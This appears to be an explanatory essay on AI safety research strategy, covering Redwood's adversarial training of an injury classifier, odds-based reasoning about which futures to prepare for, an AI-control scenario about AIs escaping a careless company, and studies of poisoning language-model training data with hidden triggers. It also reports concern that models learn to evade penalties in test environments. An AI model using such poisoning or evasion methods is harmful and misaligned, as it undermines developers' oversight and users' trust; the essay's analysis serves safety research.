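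In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had just come back as executive director, gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything neural networks do has an explanation, but puts the odds below even that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. His earlier estimate of 25–50% concerned a method that looks sound on paper and had no deadline, so the 10% does not revise it. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

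### The case against reasoning in the limit

Advocates of "pragmatic AI safety" object to research that takes one quantity to its limit, as when someone dismisses a safety measure because an infinitely powerful adversary would defeat it. They reply that defenses can improve too, so what matters is the gap between attacker and defender. Information security workers don't expect perfect protection and try to make attacks harder. For the same reason, the advocates consider an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% safe highly valuable. They also complain that assuming a superintelligence leaves researchers with little feedback on their progress, though they accept the assumption as a useful exercise.

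This objection is strong against anyone who treats partial protection as worthless, but weaker against Shlegeris's argument for generality, since one researcher can look for a method that withstands anything while others improve existing methods. The complaint about feedback is harder to answer, because Christiano's failure stories give quick feedback only on whether an idea holds up in theory.

### A test on violent fiction

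Redwood's project to stop a language model from writing about injuries tested a worst-case goal experimentally. In his comments on Shlegeris's post, Steinhardt predicted that full robustness would be impossible with the techniques then available. He expected even a fairly restricted adversary to defeat any defense that preserved good performance on ordinary tests, but he thought Redwood would learn interesting things by trying.

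Shlegeris wrote in his account for Redwood Research that he was unsure how seriously to take the word "never" in the goal. He suggested aiming for enough "nines" of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) that the team would have to invent something new. In davidad's terms, this is a very strict quantile case.

For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the team first trained a classifier on about 166,000 passages, each with three sentences of a story and a one-sentence continuation. The team then added examples designed to fool the classifier. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more, and contractors made another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The final classifier rejected any continuation it rated more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but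 readers comparing filtered and unfiltered stories still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three batches |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

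In the random test of 100,033 passages, about one in 50,000 contained a missed injury. A contractor trying to find one needed 20 minutes even without the tool. Adversarial training doubled the work of finding a failure, which is little protection against a determined attacker. The random test was too small to detect any improvement in reliability on random passages.

Redwood's first announcement presented the results as progress. A commenter asked whether the project had really worked, since the team had only doubled the effort needed to break the classifier. The team later said its tone had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. One team member had needed only about 40 minutes to construct an example of a blatant injury that the classifier rated 0.10% likely to be an injury.

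The outcome fits Steinhardt's prediction but doesn't prove it. The team said it had not established a negative result either, because its own choices could explain the failure. The classifier was small and had not learned to recognize the adversarial examples at an ordinary 50% threshold. Contractors mostly submitted borderline injuries because the team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible, and the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Many failures were also misunderstandings, which a larger model might avoid without being any better aligned. But when a commenter showed that GPT-3 could recognize a blatant injury the classifier had missed, the team answered that the failure came from an attack on its own classifier. Another model should be tested by how easily someone can find a failure in it.

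The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the attacks' style. Christiano describes a more dangerous version of this problem in *Returning to ARC*. Developers in 2026 can penalize bad behavior in test environments, but a model may respond by trying harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely. He adds that people still have no idea which changes to a model's inputs might make it fail, because they do not understand why it works.

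## Choosing which futures to work on, and guarding against many small risks

Researchers cannot prepare equally for every way that AI might turn out. Shlegeris's fourth reason for pessimistic assumptions is that work may do more good in a worse future than the one you expect. He supposes that humanity's chance of success, *p*, is a logistic function of alignment progress, *a*, minus the difficulty of the problem, *d*. In other words, the logarithm of the odds of success equals that difference:

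ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A little more progress then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when P(doom) is 1% or 99%, so the same progress does about 25 times as much good at even odds. People with a low P(doom) should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people with a high one should work on worlds that are better. Shlegeris says this reasoning is common among people who think about global catastrophic biological risks, and cites Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *Peak defence vs trough defence in biosecurity* as an example.

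Shlegeris advises people whose P(doom) is above 50% to work on better worlds, and only people below 50% to work on worse ones. One commenter thought he had this backwards. They imagined having a P(doom) of 99%, or 50% if they turned out to be pleasantly wrong about a line of research, and concluded that they should work on the better world. That agrees with Shlegeris's advice, because their P(doom) is above 50%.

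### Multiplying the odds

Yudkowsky gave the pessimist's version in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a startup that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, dismisses the worry that someone could trick the drones into giving away money. Amber, an investor, wants Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, because she thinks raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

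Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, but that would only cut the odds of failure from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. She thinks extra effort could make a lot of sense for a project that started with a 15% chance. The table shows the effect of the same fivefold improvement in the odds from different starting points.

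| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

A small improvement helps most when the odds of success are even, while a large one helps most when the odds start somewhat lower. A researcher hoping for a breakthrough should therefore aim at slightly harder worlds than one who expects to make small improvements.

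Coral's example also shows why a pessimist should take seriously the chance of being wrong. She has never met Topaz and admits that Amber may have misdescribed him. If she thought there was a 1% probability that the project really had a 15% chance, that possibility would add about 0.3 percentage points to the expected benefit of helping, while the other 99% would add less than a thousandth of a point. Almost all of the expected benefit would therefore come from the hopeful possibility, though she might still have better uses for her time.

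### How likely is the world?

Shlegeris's comparison leaves out the probability of each world. Suppose someone thinks P(doom) is 1% in the world they expect and 50% in a surprisingly bad one, and that these are the only two possibilities. If the bad world has probability *q*, work aimed at it does more good when

0.25 × *q* > 0.0099 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 4%. This is a low bar for a confident optimist, but it rises quickly as the expected world gets worse. If P(doom) in the expected world is 25%, the bad world has to be at least 43% likely. An optimist can also miss even the low bar by combining several pessimistic assumptions, since two independent surprises with a 10% chance each lead to a world with a probability of only 1%.

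A single estimate of P(doom) is not enough to decide which futures to work on. Redwood's rough estimate of 25% in 2021 could mean that the risk is 25% in every world, and then this argument gives no reason to focus on one over another. It could also mean an even chance of a world with a 50% risk and a world with almost none. Nearly all the useful work would then be in the riskier world, and focusing on that world would not require assuming anything especially unlikely.

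### Neglect, tractability and what is at stake

Two more factors matter. For a given world, the value of a little more effort is roughly

*P* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *r* × *s*,

where *P* is the probability of that world, *r* is how much progress the effort buys there, and *s* is how much better success would be than failure. Shlegeris's argument concerns only the second term.

Steinhardt liked the illustration but objected that it does not single out worlds with a 50% P(doom). If everyone else were working on those, he would work on worlds with a 90% P(doom). If the two kinds of world are equally likely, and each person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on that kind, the 90% worlds are the better choice when they have fewer than 36% as many researchers. Steinhardt also found it plausible that the problem is more tractable in worlds with a 10% P(doom),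 and would prefer those if all three kinds were equally neglected. By the formula, effort there would need to produce about 2.8 times as much progress to match effort on a 50% world.

He added that many ideas are useful in more than one world, as are recruiting, training and building organizations. This favors neglected problems that look tractable and relevant whatever happens. He did not think this outweighs everything else, but suspected that it explained part of his disagreement with Redwood. It weakens the case for choosing a world, because a researcher can develop a widely useful method without choosing one.

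Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, applies similar accounting to the question of when AI will fully automate AI research. It compares how much good people could do in each scenario, leaving aside how likely each one is. The conclusion depends partly on the value of a future without an AI takeover, which the note estimates is 30–50% higher if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Work aimed at the early scenario would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more to be worth as much. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once meet that condition, while funders have more influence if automation comes later, because large sums take time to spend well. A researcher and a funder can therefore have good reasons to prepare for different scenarios even if they share the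 same forecast.

Another commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that researchers should also consider how bad failure would be. In the commenter's example, P(doom) might be low because making an AI do what its operator wants turns out to be easy. That could make deliberate misuse more dangerous, so alignment work that also protects against misuse might still be very valuable. The commenter said they prioritize s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, over other existential risks mainly because of this kind of reasoning.

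This changes the meaning of "worst case" from a world where success is hard to a world where failure is terrible. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because preventing an outcome ten times as bad is worth as much even if you can change its probability only a tenth as much. But people can always imagine something worse and less likely, so anyone using the argument has to estimate how likely the outcome is and what work could do about it. The commenter accepted that the argument has a limit when the chances become absurdly small.

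### The scenarios Redwood prepares for

Shlegeris applied his own advice in January 2025, in *Ten people on the inside*. He described several levels of caution AI developers might show. The most cautious would want less than a 1% chance that their AIs escape in the first year of use. He thought competition would probably prevent developers from meeting that standard, and worried that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a large lead.

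Shlegeris concentrated on a company in a hurry whose leaders do not take misalignment seriously, but where ten employees do. He imagined these employees having about 3% of the company's computing power and little political influence. Their safety measures would have to use few resources and cause almost no trouble for anyone else, or colleagues would remove the measures. He planned for this situation because it seemed fairly likely if powerful AI came soon, and because people could substantially improve it. He said it was an important part of the motivation for Redwood's research on control, which means using an AI safely even if it may be misaligned.

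These reasons correspond to how likely the world is and how much difference effort makes in it, so the scenario is not pessimism for its own sake. One commenter objected to the second reason. They thought that almost no useful safety measure leaves other people's work undisturbed, and guessed that the team would get nearer 0.3% of the computing power. They still believed that useful research was possible with that much, and that checking the company's own use of its AI after the fact might cause acceptably little disruption. If the commenter was wrong about these possibilities, the scenario could be very likely and still not worth planning for.

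Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt has also planned for a more responsible company than he expects. The roadmap he wrote with a colleague, summarized in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, because they expect companies to behave much less reasonably. Even if a company follows the plan, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. That would put P(doom) near or above 50%, where the logistic argument favors looking at better worlds. Greenblatt also helped develop the ideas in Shlegeris's essay, so the two scenarios look more like effort spread across possible futures than a disagreement.

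Some people work on a scenario because they want to work where they can make the most difference. When a critic calls the scenario far-fetched, Shlegeris recommends that they agree it is surprisingly bad and then give this reason. The critic can still reply that the scenario is too unlikely to justify the work, that the work would achieve little, or that enough people are already doing it. Merely repeating that the scenario probably won't happen does not answer the argument.

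### Many unlikely failures

The fifth reason, Murphyjitsu, applies even if no single scenario is likely. Shlegeris does not expect a terrorist to corrupt an AI's training data by joining the people who label it, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. As with repeated training runs, small risks add up. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%, rising to about 63% if each has a 1% chance. The argument's strength therefore depends on guesses about these risks that nobody can check precisely.

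A commenter had seen the same problem at a mortgage startup whose app relied on a dozen outside services. Each worked at least 95% of the time, yet the app was often down. If each worked exactly 95% of the time and failures were independent, all twelve would be working at the same time only 54% of the time. For the app to work 99% of the time, each would have to work about 99.92% of the time.

Failures that share a cause lower the total risk. If the twelve services always failed together, the app would work 95% of the time, and if 100 routes to disaster shared one cause, their combined risk would be 1% instead of 63%. If most of the scenarios on a list would happen only at a careless company, it is also better to make the company more careful than to deal with them one by one. But common causes make backup measures less effective. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems together miss only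 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same problems.

How many small risks are worth removing depends on what prevention costs. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and there are 100 independent routes to it, each with a 0.1% chance of causing it. Closing one route is worth about $900,000, so it makes sense only if it costs less than that. If each route has a 1% chance, closing one is worth about $3.7 million rather than $10 million (1% of $1 billion), because one of the other 99 would probably cause the disaster anyway. Closing a route becomes more valuable as fewer remain, so someone who can close only a few of many serious routes may do better to look for a single measure that blocks most of them.

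Shlegeris replies to a critic that the scenario probably won't come up, but that it still seems worth trying to eliminate all these unlikely ways for things to go wrong. He leaves open how much time this would take, so a good objection would be that the time could prevent more harm elsewhere.

### Poisoned training data

The terrorist labeller scenario looks less far-fetched alongside other causes of bad data. A commenter pointed out that a disgruntled employee, a criminal group, a government or internet trolls could corrupt data in much the same way, as could a software bug or an intern's mistake. The commenter said all of these had already damaged data in important software projects. Describing a risk narrowly can make it look smaller than it is, because what matters is the combined probability of everything that would have the same effect.

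Research has also shown that an attacker may need very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. Adding 100 documents did not work, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to attack.

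By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that damage to a model's general quality grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted data. A large clean dataset therefore gives some protection against general damage, but apparently much less against a hidden trigger.

An attacker may not need access to the developer's systems either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text in public comments on web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would reach a training set. Most attempts would fail at the start, because only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. When the planted text survived extraction from the page, filters like those developers use let through only about 5.5% of it. Text planted through online advertisements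 did not get through. Training models on small amounts of such text shifted their preferences between rival companies. Later training on clean examples of helpful behavior removed more of this effect in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model but less than 15% in one roughly ten times as large.

The closest match to Shlegeris's example is an attack on the human judgments that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a malicious labeller who can only reverse their own judgments as arguably the most realistic attacker at this stage. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which reversing 0.3% of the judgments could manipulate a model. One person on a team of 300 who share the work equally supplies about 0.33% of the judgments.

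These findings are evidence that an attempt at poisoning is more likely to succeed than previously thought. They provide little evidence about how many people will try, and making a model write gibberish or prefer one carmaker to another is far from catastrophic. The risk probably deserves to rank higher among unlikely failures than it did in 2021, but it is not a reason to expect disaster.

Poisoning also shows that the same list can contain both accidents and deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one route blocked can try another, so developers need a defense against deliberate poisoning that works however the bad data arrived, such as a test for hidden behavior in the finished model.

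### Why plans run late

Greenblatt suggested the sixth reason, that people in general are too optimistic about their plans. The best-known evidence comes from Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), who asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

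| Estimate or result | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted, and about half finished by their worst-case date. A year later, the same psychologists reported that only 45% of students finished various academic projects by the date they had said they were 99% sure of meeting.

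Even the students' worst-case forecasts were too hopeful on average, but this is evidence about what people imagine when asked for a worst case, not a reason to assume the worst. The right response is to correct the forecast using the record of similar work, which here means multiplying the best guess by about 1.6. A student who did so would expect to need 55 days and could plan around that. Assuming the true worst case, in which the thesis is never finished, would not help with planning.

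Buehler and colleagues also tested a correction of this kind. Students who had to connect their past experience with the task in front of them no longer made overoptimistic predictions. The researchers also found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. A laboratory should therefore be suspicious of its own schedule, but an outside critic who already doubts that schedule has less reason to adjust for optimism again.

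AI alignment lacks a good record for such a correction. Nobody has tried to align a superintelligence, and it is unclear how much we can learn from student theses, or even large software projects, about the chance of failing altogether rather than finishing late. Having many parts is an obvious reason for a plan to go wrong, as the mortgage startup found, so someone who has already added up the individual risks should not also apply the full correction. But lists of risks are always incomplete, and a record of past projects includes failures that nobody thought to list.

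A gloomier forecast also changes where an optimist should work. If the correction raises P(doom) in the expected world from 1% to 10%, it is better to work on a world where P(doom) is 50% only if the chance of ending up in that world is above about 26%, up from 4% before the correction.
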